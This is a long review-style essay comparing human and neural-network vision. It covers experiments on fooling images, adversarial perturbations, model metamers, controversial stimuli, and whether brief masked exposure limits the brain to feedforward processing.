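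The published reviews of Dujmović and colleagues' paper include a long defence of the original study, evidently written by one of that study's two authors. The reviewer compares the dispute to a diet trial, arguing that if 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet isn't useless, even if most of them lose very little. The reviewer also notes that a result of 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% that readers would probably assume.

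Both sides are right about the statistics. The share of people above chance is good evidence that some agreement exists, but the average is a better guide to how much. In the tests with 48 labels, there wasn't much. Dujmović and colleagues softened their criticism of the original method after the reviews and made this same distinction.

The agreement was also uneven. One of the fooling images looks like a chain-link fence, and people usually called it that. Another, which the network labels "computer keyboard", contains rows of rectangles. On 21 of the 48 pictures, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance. The reviewer counts only nine below chance in one of these experiments, apparently because Dujmović and colleagues required a statistically significant difference. When they ranked the labels by how many people chose them, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average.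 Random choices would put it around the middle of the 48, so people's answers were related to the network's, but only loosely.

### Harder choices and different pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five new experiments, with 200 people in each. The first tested whether people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour. The researchers showed ten of the fooling images with four labels each. One group saw the network's label with three random ones. The other group saw it with three labels chosen because they shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labels "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when they were chosen to match the picture. Random guessing would give 25%.

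The network had given its own label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 labels available, including these rivals. People evidently could not narrow the picture down to one class in the same way. But this comparison is biased too. The network's confidence was guaranteed, because an algorithm evolved the images to produce it, while researchers picked rivals that looked plausible to people. The reviewer raised the problem with the choice of rivals. Dujmović and colleagues accepted the risk and say they don't claim that agreement would fall close to chance with all 1,000 labels.

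The choice of picture mattered as much as the choice of labels. In the second experiment, a separate group of people picked which of five fooling images for each class looked most and least like that class. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. So agreement on one "penguin" picture doesn't show that people and the network generally agree on what looks like a penguin.

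The third experiment included images that an algorithm had made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. With ten options, agreement was about 13.5% for the more regular patterns and 10.4%, no better than guessing, for those that looked like noise.

In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started with random pixels and adjusted them until a network was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. People saw three of these images with photographs of the class and tried to pick the image that matched. They did no better than chance, and no image produced agreement significantly above chance. The critical reviewer accepts this result but attributes it to the limits of human eyesight.

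Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation. They point out that a single algorithm produced both images that people could match to the network's label and images that they couldn't. Some other attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and people can see these changes clearly. The reviewer accepts the argument for the patterned images but not for the noisy ones. Nobody in this exchange tested the noisy images with a simulated retina, so the fourth experiment doesn't settle the question.

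The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had classified the same way. If images that transfer between networks also transfer to people, people should have agreed with the networks more often on these images. Their agreement was above chance with random labels but below chance with rival labels. With rival labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

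The study's design partly explains the contrast between 90% and 10%. The researchers chose the images because these ten networks agreed on them, so high agreement among the same ten was inevitable. Networks not used in the selection would have given a fairer figure. One of the researchers also removed any image that looked like a real example of its class, which excluded the pictures most likely to produce human agreement. To choose the rival labels, the researchers asked 20 other people to name each picture and used their answers as a guide. Agreement below chance is not very surprising when people can choose a label close to one that other people came up with.

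### What above-chance agreement shows

The creators of the fooling images described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". People agree with the network's labels more often than chance, which shows that this isn't true of all of them. Many contain visible hints of the class the network assigns. According to the reviewer, the lead creator later accepted that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the original claim was only that such images are possible, and their fourth experiment supports that claim.

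The agreement does not show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. A network might label a picture "volcano" because of some complicated pattern, while people choose "volcano" over "bagel" because the picture is orange. Zhou and Firestone tried to rule this out by using the network's second choice as the rival label. But when a network is almost certain of its first choice, its ranking of the other labels may mean little to people, so its second choice may not be the hardest rival for them. Agreement fell sharply with better-chosen rivals, which suggests that simple features explain much of the original result.

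Low agreement is equally weak evidence that people and networks work in fundamentally different ways, since agreement depends on which labels and pictures the researchers choose. This gives the second view some support, because the network's answers to fooling images look less bizarre once people have to answer in the same format. Brief exposure can't be the reason, since people had plenty of time in these experiments. For perturbed photographs, where the correct label is available to both people and networks, the second view has to rely on other inequalities, such as how long people look, what their eyes can pick up and how strong an attack they face.

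### Asking more sensitive questions

A test can also miss an influence because its task is not sensitive enough. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) demonstrated this with sound. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition program still recognized them but human listeners could not write them down, and had reported that 0% of listeners understood the commands. Lepori and Firestone made clips with the same method and recruited 100 people for each of five experiments with easier tasks. Listeners had to tell the clips from similar sounds that contained no speech, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, or answer simple sums. They showed some understanding in all five experiments, even though the clips were hard to transcribe.

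The distorted clips started out as ordinary speech, so listeners heard what remained of a real message, whereas a photograph of a cat that an attacker has perturbed towards "dog" never contained a dog. The study therefore can't show that such a perturbation affects people, but it is a good reason to ask them a more sensitive question than "cat or dog?", such as which of two cats looks more like a dog.

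## Third view: people and networks categorise differently even in fair tests

The third view is that people and networks use different features to decide what a picture shows, so they would make different mistakes however fair the test. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue this at length in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), and count adversarial images as dramatic evidence of the difference. They reject some researchers' suggestion that these images are simply a network's visual illusions, arguing that people's illusions are nothing like them. They also give little weight to adversarial training, because people don't need to be trained on attacked pictures. On whether people can guess a network's answers, they agree with Dujmović and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on this paper.

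### Why good predictions don't show a shared mechanism

Much of Bowers and colleagues' argument concerns the evidence that networks resemble the brain. A benchmark called Brain-Score, for example, ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts activity in IT cortex. They borrow an example to explain why such a ranking can mislead. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, yet the two work in entirely different ways.

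Something similar can happen with networks. Members of the same group added a pixel or small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the object's class. Networks trained on these photographs learned to classify by the pixels and ignored the objects. The researchers later used representational similarity analysis to compare such networks with recordings from IT in macaques. For every pair of pictures, they measured how differently the network responded to the two, did the same for the monkeys' neurons, and calculated how well the two sets of differences matched. When the patches were suitably placed, a network that classified objects by a patch matched IT as well as one trained on ordinary photographs.

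The researchers placed the patches so that two classes had patches close together if IT responded to those classes in similar ways. Because they engineered the match, it doesn't follow that the scores of ordinary networks are equally misleading. But features also occur together in ordinary photographs. Cats have both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that relies on fur could still predict neurons that respond to outlines. When other researchers gave a cat's outline the skin of an elephant, people called the picture a cat and an ordinary network labelled it an elephant.

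The brain data were also limited when Bowers and colleagues wrote. Brain-Score's comparison with IT relied on data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

If they are right, the first view loses some support, because it assumes that the first pass of human vision works much like a network. But Elsayed and colleagues' results are a difficulty for the third view. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one thing about a picture at a time, and Elsayed and colleagues did roughly that with their flipped perturbations. They found a bias towards the attacker's target, which would be surprising if people and networks had no features in common.

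### Activity inside AlexNet and inside the brain

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used adversarial images to compare processing in the human brain with processing in AlexNet, an early and much-studied classifier with eight layers. They made two adversarial images for each of 40 photographs. One was the photograph with faint noise added, which changed AlexNet's answer but not a person's. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. Three people, one of them a member of the team, viewed each image for two seconds in an fMRI scanner, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen.

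In all five visual areas measured, from V1 to the lateral occipital cortex, the perturbed photographs produced responses much closer to those for the originals than the noise patterns did. This fits what people reported seeing. AlexNet's answers showed the opposite, but in its first six layers, activity for the perturbed photographs was also closer to activity for the originals. The seventh layer showed no clear difference, and only in the last layer, which produces the answer, were the noise patterns closer.

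Zhang and colleagues conclude that activity matches perception in the brain but not in AlexNet. Their results can also be read as weaker support for the third view. A perturbed photograph has nearly the same pixels as the original, so early visual areas should respond similarly to both, whatever the person perceives. Most of AlexNet's layers also responded similarly to both. The researchers then used only the original photographs to fit formulas that predicted brain responses from AlexNet's activity. These formulas still worked for the perturbed photographs in 113 of 120 cases, but failed for the noise patterns in 111. For perturbed photographs, the difference between people and AlexNet may therefore lie mostly in how AlexNet gets from its internal activity to a label.

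All of these results are compatible with the first view. Two seconds is ample time for recurrent processing, and the fMRI signal mixes recurrent activity with activity from the first pass. Zhang and colleagues list AlexNet's lack of recurrent connections as one of three possible reasons for the difference.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart. *MAME* (2025), a paper on finding metamers with human feedback, gives the classic example from colour vision. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they have the same effect on each type.

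Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity in one layer almost matched the activity that a photograph had produced there. In a feedforward network, the later layers depend only on that activity, so they match as well, and the network gives the new image the photograph's label. If the network discards only details that people also discard, people should recognise the object too.

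About 20 people in each experiment saw an image followed by a noise mask, then clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed. They recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photograph, but did worse with each later stage. For the last layers they were close to chance, which is about 6% with 16 options, and many of the images looked like noise. All ten ordinary classifiers in the study gave this result, including five trained on larger image collections, and so did networks trained without labels. Networks trained to rely less on texture did no better, so reliance on texture can't be the whole problem.

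Because the images were masked, these results are some evidence against the first view. If the first pass of human vision treated the images as the network does, people should have had some idea of the object when the mask cut later processing short. The strength of this evidence depends on how much recurrent processing the mask stopped.

The study also supports Bowers and colleagues' warning about predictions. Among 26 networks, those that better matched recordings from V1, V2, V4 or IT did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

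A metamer is nearly the reverse of an adversarial image. Feather and colleagues kept the network's classification the same while the picture became unrecognisable to people. Making a network robust to adversarial images does not necessarily solve the problem with metamers. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

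Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found another limit of adversarial training. They searched for images that changed the activity in one layer as much as possible while keeping the network's response for a class such as "cup" nearly the same. They then asked 25 people to classify the images, choosing from 12 options. People recognised the images from an adversarially trained network more often than those from an ordinary one, but the advantage was smaller when the images had been made to change activity in a deeper layer. That network's training had limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to any one pixel. Networks trained with a per-pixel limit did not show the same decline, but the researchers tested those images only on other networks.

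One of Feather and colleagues' results complicates the third view. Other networks usually failed to recognise a network's late-layer metamers too, and they mostly failed on the same images as people did. Much of the information a network discards is therefore specific to that network, rather than discarded by all networks but used by people.

### Making robust networks disagree

Researchers can also show people controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks label differently, and see which network people agree with. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that nearly all people and all networks read ordinary handwritten digits correctly, so researchers can't use those digits to tell which network works more like a person. For that, they need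 images on which the networks disagree, such as one that the first network confidently labels "3" and the second labels "7".

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with four adversarially trained networks, all among the most robust available. Two were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions, and two were transformers, which can relate distant regions directly. Developers had trained all four to withstand changes of up to 4/255. On 1,000 test photographs, the networks classified 71% to 80% correctly before an attack of this size and 42% to 62% after it.

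To make an image, the researchers picked two networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then looked for an image $X$ that minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_1(A \mid X) \;-\; \log P_2(B \mid X)$$

where $P_1(A \mid X)$ is the first network's probability for its target class $A$, and $P_2(B \mid X)$ is the second network's probability for $B$. If both probabilities are 90%, $\mathcal{L}$ is about 0.2. If one is 99% and the other is 1%, it is about 4.6. The search therefore has to satisfy both networks at once.

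Earlier work on simpler pictures adjusted the pixels directly, and people often could not recognise the images made to make two adversarially trained networks disagree. The objection to the fooling images in the second view applies to these images too, because a classifier has no label for "nothing in particular". Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a photograph-like image. Their search varied 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the image's appearance and two controlled the mixture of the two classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, it generated 22 candidate images, scored them with the formula and moved towards the better ones.

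Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes give 56 ways to assign different targets to the two networks in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in total. All of them contain object-like forms, though some are hard to describe.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online, so each image received ten judgements. Participants could choose only between the two target classes, and they also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. For the networks, the researchers counted whichever of the same two classes had the higher score as the answer.

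This deals with the complaint that networks must pick from a fixed list while people can give any answer. It also avoids two of the other inequalities. There were no original photographs that people had already labelled, so the researchers could compare how well a network agreed with people to how well people agreed with one another. The disagreement also did not depend on faint noise that people might miss, because BigGAN produced coarse 128-by-128-pixel images, which the researchers then enlarged.

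| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on images aimed at it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four with people, on images aimed at the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further adversarially trained networks with people (average) | 67.3% |
| Pairs of those 17 networks with each other (average) | 67.2% |
| People with each other (average) | 81.3% |
| Guessing | 50% |

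### What the 50% does and doesn't mean

The low agreement in the top row is partly a result of arithmetic. The two networks paired for each image always disagree about it, so a person choosing between their two answers must agree with exactly one of them. Over all the images, people's average agreement with the four networks therefore has to be 50%, whatever they answer. People could still have agreed with one network most of the time, which would have pushed the average for the others below 50%, but no network stood out in this way.

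Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a network could have scored well above chance. For each of the four networks, they generated answers from 60 simulated people who shared that network's preferences, with enough variation to make them as inconsistent as the real people. Each network agreed with its simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of its own targeted images. So the way the researchers made the images does not force every network down to chance, and a network that categorised as people do would have scored far higher than any of the four did.

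Unclear images can't explain the result either. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people at least 85% of the time. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks agreed with them 45% to 55% of the time, and no more often when people said they were certain. Two of the networks did slightly better on a measure that also took confidence into account, but the relationship was weak.

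The simulation does not show how common these disagreements are. A search for a network's mistakes will find them even if they are rare, so we can infer little from the 50% figure about pictures that nobody chose for this purpose. The figures for the 17 further networks are more informative, because the researchers did not use those networks to make or select any images. They averaged 67.3%, a little over halfway from guessing to the level at which people agree with one another, and the best reached only 73.2%. More robust networks did not agree with people more often, although 17 networks are too few to detect a modest relationship.

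These results are compatible with successful adversarial training, which makes a network's answers stable only near ordinary photographs. BigGAN's images can lie far from any photograph. Reznik and colleagues conclude that a network can resist attack and still place the boundaries between classes differently from people.

The study is therefore strong evidence that answer formats don't explain the whole gap. It is less informative about recurrence, because all four targeted networks are feedforward and people could look at each image for as long as they liked, with no brief or masked condition. People's first impressions might agree with the networks more often than their considered answers do.

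### Nobody singled people out

The best reply to the third view starts with the rise in agreement shown in the table. The same four networks agreed with people about half the time on images aimed at them, but 65% to 72% of the time on images aimed at other networks. This partial agreement is well above chance for all 21 networks in the study. The worst results appeared only when a search targeted the network being tested, and nobody ran such a search on a person.

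It would be very hard to run this kind of search on a person. One search could score up to 11,000 candidate images, and it received exact probabilities for each. People judged about 200 images in a 20-minute session, so one person would need about 18 hours to judge the candidates for a single image, and would give much cruder answers. Experimenters have begun to aim attacks at brains, but without this kind of access to a person's judgements. Each of us may have odd blind spots that such a search would expose, and Reznik and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

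Feather and colleagues face the same question about metamers, since they can't compute one for an individual human brain. They doubt that people have as many peculiarities as ordinary networks, because adversarial training and some design changes made the networks' metamers less peculiar. Object recognition evidently doesn't require such peculiarities, which is a reason to think people might lack them, though it isn't evidence that they do.

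Reznik and colleagues' stronger answer is to compare the 17 further networks with individual people, since the search singled out neither. People still agreed with each other more than the networks agreed with them, by 14 percentage points. This comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers selected every image for a disagreement between two adversarially trained networks and none for a disagreement between two people. The 17 networks also include close relatives of the four used in the search. The 14 points therefore measure the gap on images that are unusually hard for networks of this kind, and the gap on a neutral set could well be smaller.

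It is also unclear how far these results generalise beyond the networks tested. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues, argues that networks can express many different theories of vision, so the failure of one design doesn't refute the rest. Golan also co-authored the 2026 experiment. Both Zhang and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns whatever separates lions from race cars, while a generative one also learns what lions look like, which might help it judge an odd image. Kriegeskorte reports that networks with generative computations predicted people's answers to controversial digits better than purely discriminative ones. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image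 generators relied on shape much as people do and made similar errors. No one has yet tested whether such classifiers would agree with people on controversial images of everyday objects.

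## Does a brief, masked image limit the brain to feedforward processing?

Elsayed and colleagues tried to limit recurrent processing by showing each picture for about 63 ms, followed by masks. They did not record brain activity, so other experiments have to establish how well this works. People's errors in the timed task are errors of feedforward vision if masking leaves only the first pass, but they are much harder to interpret if a good deal of recurrent processing remains.

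### Which loops a mask can interrupt

Lamme and Roelfsema explained masking in 2000 as a mismatch in V1, where feedback about the picture arrives when neurons are already responding to the mask. A neuron that signalled the edge of a cat's ear a moment ago now signals part of a random pattern, so the feedback arrives too late to strengthen its response to the ear. *The Limits of Feedforward Vision* (Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly, 2012) builds on this account and cites brain-imaging studies in which masking weakened the link between activity in low and high visual areas and made the picture much harder to see.

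Whether feedback arrives before the mask depends on the length of the loop. Suppose the picture's signals reach area $A$ at time $t_A$ and a higher area $B$ at time $t_B$, and feedback takes a further time $f$ to travel from $B$ back to $A$. If the mask appears $s$ milliseconds after the picture and its signals travel at the same speed, they reach $A$ at $t_A + s$. The feedback gets there first if

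$$t_B + f < t_A + s, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad (t_B - t_A) + f < s$$

The left side of the second inequality is the time a signal needs to go from $A$ to $B$ and back. A mask therefore interrupts loops that take longer than $s$ milliseconds but comes too late to stop a signal from completing a shorter loop once. Lateral processing within an area can start as soon as the area responds, so it has the full $s$ milliseconds before the mask arrives.

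The arrival times given earlier for human vision produce this timeline for a 63 ms exposure with masks straight after it:

| Time after the picture appears | Event |
|---|---|
| 55–70 ms | The picture's signals reach V1, where lateral processing can begin |
| 63 ms | The first mask replaces the picture on the screen |
| 65–80 ms | Feedback from a higher area starts to change V1's response, on the fastest estimate |
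| About 100 ms | Feedback reaches V1, according to most reports |
| 118–133 ms | The mask's signals reach V1 |
| 139–151 ms | Neurons in the temporal lobe start responding to the picture |
| 150 ms at the earliest, more often 200–300 ms | Feedback arrives from frontal and parietal areas that direct attention |
| 202–214 ms | The mask's signals reach the temporal lobe |
| 263 ms | The last mask disappears |

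These times come from different people, tasks and recording methods, so they are only approximate. The fastest estimate for feedback also may not apply here. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly point out that it comes from the dorsal stream, a separate pathway that handles motion and location, and that the ventral stream may not be as fast.

Even without that estimate, feedback usually reaches V1 some 20 or 30 ms before the mask does. In a loop between V1 and the temporal lobe, the upward trip alone takes roughly 70 to 95 ms, so the mask reaches V1 before the temporal lobe can send anything back. A 63 ms exposure therefore probably cuts off long loops but leaves time for lateral processing and for feedback between neighbouring areas.

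### Exposure, mask and response times

"Time-limited" can refer to how long the picture stays on the screen, how soon the mask appears after the picture does, or how long the person has to answer. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the mask replaced the picture immediately, so the first two times were the same. A short exposure alone does not stop recurrent processing, because the visual system keeps responding after the picture disappears.

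Xie and colleagues showed every picture for 17 ms but varied when the mask began, either 34 ms or about 617 ms after the picture appeared. They treat the later mask as leaving recurrent processing intact for more than half a second, even though the picture was shown just as briefly.

Participants in the adversarial experiment had more than two seconds after the last mask to respond. They could use that time to remember what they had seen, compare the two options and guess, all of which involve communication between brain areas in both directions. So even if a mask keeps feedback from refining the picture in V1, people can still think about whatever they managed to see.

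### What masking changes in the human brain

Xie and colleagues used their two mask timings to isolate recurrent activity. They showed 24 photographs of everyday objects to 31 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), and to 27 people in an fMRI scanner. They used a computer program to predict from the brain activity which of two objects a person had seen. Each mask was a rapid sequence of textures paired with the picture at random, so activity caused by the mask could not help the program distinguish the objects.

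In the EEG data, the program began to succeed about 70 ms after the picture appeared, whichever mask followed. From 110 to 560 ms it did better with the late mask, and the difference was largest at 230 ms. The researchers also trained the program on one mask timing and tested it on the other. From about 120 ms, it did much worse than when they used the same timing for both. The early mask had therefore changed the pattern of activity that represented each object.

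In the fMRI recordings, the lateral occipital cortex's responses to pictures with an early mask best matched a middle layer of AlexNet, the eight-layer classifier. With a late mask, they best matched its final layer. Xie and colleagues conclude that recurrent processing shifts this area towards more complex features, though they can't tell whether it adds new features or strengthens existing ones.

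This is good evidence that early masks spare the beginning of the response and alter what comes later, but weaker evidence that the later change is a loss of recurrent processing. A mask that appears at 34 ms should reach V1 at around 90 to 105 ms, just before the two conditions start to differ. From then on, it could disrupt feedback to V1 or the signals that V1 is still sending forward, and either would fit the timing.

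Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers dispute their assumption about masking, and they consider whether an early mask only weakens the signal. They reply that the program still identified objects reliably within the early-mask condition and failed mainly when it had to transfer between conditions. This is evidence against a mere loss of strength, but the mask may still have changed the feedforward signal, since a shorter or partly corrupted input could also produce a different pattern in higher areas.

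Their data also show that some patterns of activity remained stable from about 150 ms onwards in both conditions, although they were less widespread with the early mask. Activity in the lateral occipital cortex peaked near 200 and 300 ms in both. Even a mask at 34 ms, much earlier than in the adversarial experiment, evidently did not limit the response to a single feedforward pass.

People could also still recognise the objects. When Xie and colleagues asked which of two objects had just appeared, participants in the EEG experiment were right 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. Cadieu and colleagues describe people and macaques as highly accurate with exposures below 100 ms, which is less than half the usual time between eye movements. Accuracy alone can't show that one feedforward pass is enough for recognition, though results like these are often taken to mean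 that it is. Short recurrent loops could equally have kept working despite the mask.

### Masks do more harm when objects are hard to see

If recurrent processing fills in missing evidence, a mask should impair recognition most when evidence is missing. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly tested this with computer-generated images of cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets. They hid parts of some objects behind soft grey spots and reduced the contrast of others to a quarter of the original. Each image appeared for 100 ms, sometimes followed immediately by a 100 ms mask, and participants picked one of the six names.

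In the 16 people analysed, the mask reduced accuracy more for heavily hidden objects than for fairly clear ones (p = 0.03), and more for low-contrast objects too (p < 0.001). Similarly, Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly's 2014 review reports that when people decide whether a photograph contains an animal, masks have more effect if the animal is farther away.

The 2012 study also included a computer model of the ventral stream with feedback connections. When half of an object was hidden, feedback gradually strengthened the model's weak early responses, but a mask that appeared too soon prevented this. When only a fifth was hidden, the model settled on an answer before the mask appeared. When the researchers removed the feedback connections, activity levelled off quickly and more time brought no improvement. The model fitted people's results closely, but the researchers had adjusted the timing of its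 mask to obtain the fit. The model shows that recurrence could explain the results, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly consider one alternative feedforward explanation, in which the signal from the mask travels along a faster channel, catches up with the signal from the picture and suppresses it. They think this is unlikely because little neural evidence supports such suppression, though they did not design the experiment to rule it out.

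Two simpler possibilities are harder to dismiss. First, low contrast delays the brain's response, so the response to a high-contrast mask could follow the response to a faint picture more closely without using any special channel. This might explain part of the contrast result, which was the stronger of the two. Second, neurons' responses vary somewhat from moment to moment, so a system without loops could do better by averaging them for longer. This would help most when the picture is hard to make out. It would also weaken the researchers' argument that a purely feedforward system should not benefit from extra time because no new information reaches it.

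Kovács and colleagues found in 1995 that IT neurons in monkeys took longer to respond selectively to a shape when part of it was hidden. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly cite this result in support of their recurrent model, because they would expect a delay if feedback has to complete the shape. But little is missing from a photograph of a cat perturbed towards "dog", so the result doesn't show whether feedback can also override misleading evidence.

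### Masks also cut short the signals going forward

A mask affects IT itself, as well as the feedback from it. Xie and colleagues cite recordings from single neurons in monkeys in which masks shortened the neurons' firing, changed its rate and affected how specific it was to a particular picture. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly cite other recordings in which masks greatly reduced the information about the picture in IT responses. They attribute this to activity caused by the mask mixing with activity caused by the picture.

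A mask should have some of this effect even without any feedback. A V1 neuron normally keeps firing and sending signals forward for a while after a picture appears. Once V1 starts responding to the mask instead, it stops sending signals about the picture. The first spikes have already reached the higher areas by then, but those areas receive signals about the picture for less time than they would without the mask.

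Whether a mask "spares feedforward processing" therefore depends on whether the phrase means only the first few spikes from each neuron or everything that travels up the ventral stream. A mask at 63 ms arrives too late to interfere with those first spikes, but it removes a large part of the total. This differs from a network, whose single pass always runs to completion.

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly describe similar evidence from a human fMRI study in which shorter exposures before a mask produced less activity in the lateral occipital cortex, and recognition declined almost exactly in step. They attribute the greater activity at longer exposures to recurrent excitation. But longer feedforward input would also increase activity, and fMRI is too slow to distinguish these two causes.

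### Objects that IT takes longer to identify

Experiments on monkeys can test recurrence without relying on a mask. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures that need extra processing time. They wanted to refute the idea that core object recognition never needs recurrence. Core object recognition is the ability to identify an object at a glance despite changes in its position, size or angle. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, a study of partly hidden objects, earlier research had supported the view that a single feedforward sweep largely accounts for this ability.

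They started with 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including computer-generated objects on cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden or deformed objects, and ordinary photographs. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each image for 100 ms and then chose between two objects. The researchers compared their performance with AlexNet's using a standard measure of how well an observer tells two things apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

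Here $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who answers "bear" for 84% of bears and 16% of other objects has a $d'$ of about 2, while someone who guesses has a $d'$ of 0.

Kar and colleagues found 266 "challenge" images, on which the primates beat AlexNet by at least 1.5, and 149 "control" images, on which the two differed by no more than 0.4. They recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex and trained simple classifiers to identify the object from each 10 ms slice of activity. The classifiers first did as well as the monkeys at a median of 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

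Neurons in IT began responding to both kinds of image at practically the same time, as did neurons in V4, so a slow start does not explain the delay. When the researchers equalised contrast and other simple properties, a delay of about 24 ms remained. The delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without a task, and in two monkeys that had never learned the task. The extra processing therefore seems to be automatic rather than a result of laboratory training or deliberate effort.

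AlexNet's activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% later. This fits the idea that an ordinary network resembles the brain's first pass more closely than the processing that follows. Deeper networks, with more than 20 layers, predicted the late activity somewhat better. Kar and colleagues suggest that the brain may use recurrent connections to do what engineers achieve by adding layers.

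A change in IT responses over time does not prove that signals are looping. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* also reports that IT responses change while a still image is on view, and leaves the cause open. But an extra 30 ms, with no delay at the start, is difficult to explain with a single pass. Kar and colleagues estimate that this is enough time for at least two further stages of processing, though they could not say where those stages are. The signals might loop between IT and earlier visual areas, within IT, or through the prefrontal cortex or deeper structures.

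### Masking the slow images

Kar and colleagues also tested the monkeys on a version of the task with a 500 ms mask after each image. They expected short exposures to hurt performance most on challenge images, and longer exposures to remove that disadvantage.

| Exposure before the mask | Monkeys' disadvantage on challenge images ($d'$) |
|---|---|
| 34 ms | 0.50 |
| 67 ms | 0.81 |
| 100 ms | 0.33 |
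| 167 ms (134 ms in the paper's figure) | 0.40 |
| 267 ms | −0.02 |

The disadvantage was statistically significant at every exposure except the longest. It was largest at 67 ms, very close to the exposure in the adversarial experiment. At 34 ms, the mask may have lowered performance on the control images too, which would shrink the difference between the two kinds of image.

These results support the link between masking and late processing, because the researchers had a separate measure of which images IT identified late. But the timing matches only roughly. Kar and colleagues place the start of the IT response at about 90 ms, so a mask after 67 ms would reach IT at about 157 ms, when IT has yet to identify many of the challenge images. A mask after 167 ms would reach it at about 257 ms, by which time IT should have identified nearly all of them, yet the monkeys still had a disadvantage.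 Perhaps the rest of the brain can use the answer only if it lasts for a while, so a mask can do harm even after IT has identified the object.

Kar and colleagues cite the preprint by Elsayed and colleagues when they say that masking limits vision to the first feedforward response. The preprint can't support that claim, because Elsayed and colleagues used masks on the same assumption without testing it. The recordings from IT are much better evidence.

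### Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex

To show that a loop contributes to recognition, researchers have to interfere with it. Kar and DiCarlo did this for one of the routes that the 2019 study had proposed. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), they silenced part of monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. The monkeys' IT activity and behaviour became more like those of feedforward models of the ventral stream. They conclude that IT needs fast processing through this area to represent objects well enough for recognition.

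IT comes earlier in the visual pathway than the prefrontal cortex, so the change in IT means that the prefrontal cortex normally influences how the visual system represents the object. Worse task performance alone would not show this, because silencing a frontal area could also disrupt a monkey's decisions or attention to the rules. Unlike masking, silencing the prefrontal cortex adds no second image to compete with the picture's signals as they travel up from the eye.

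The monkeys had one less source of feedback, but their lateral connections and the loops between visual areas were still in place, so their visual systems were not purely feedforward. The result suggests that a brief, masked exposure is most likely to disturb recurrent processing that loops through the front of the brain. That loop is long, and most frontal feedback in people arrives at about the time the mask reaches the temporal lobe, or later.

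### How far "time-limited" means "feedforward"

None of these experiments used adversarial images. The challenge images come closest, because Kar and colleagues chose ones in which primates identified objects more accurately than a network did. But these were difficult views of objects, without perturbations computed to push the network towards a particular wrong answer. If the first view is right, an adversarial picture of a cat should produce early IT activity that indicates "dog" and later activity that indicates "cat". The delay for challenge images makes such a correction plausible but doesn't show that it happens, since IT might be slow to identify an object without first indicating the wrong one.

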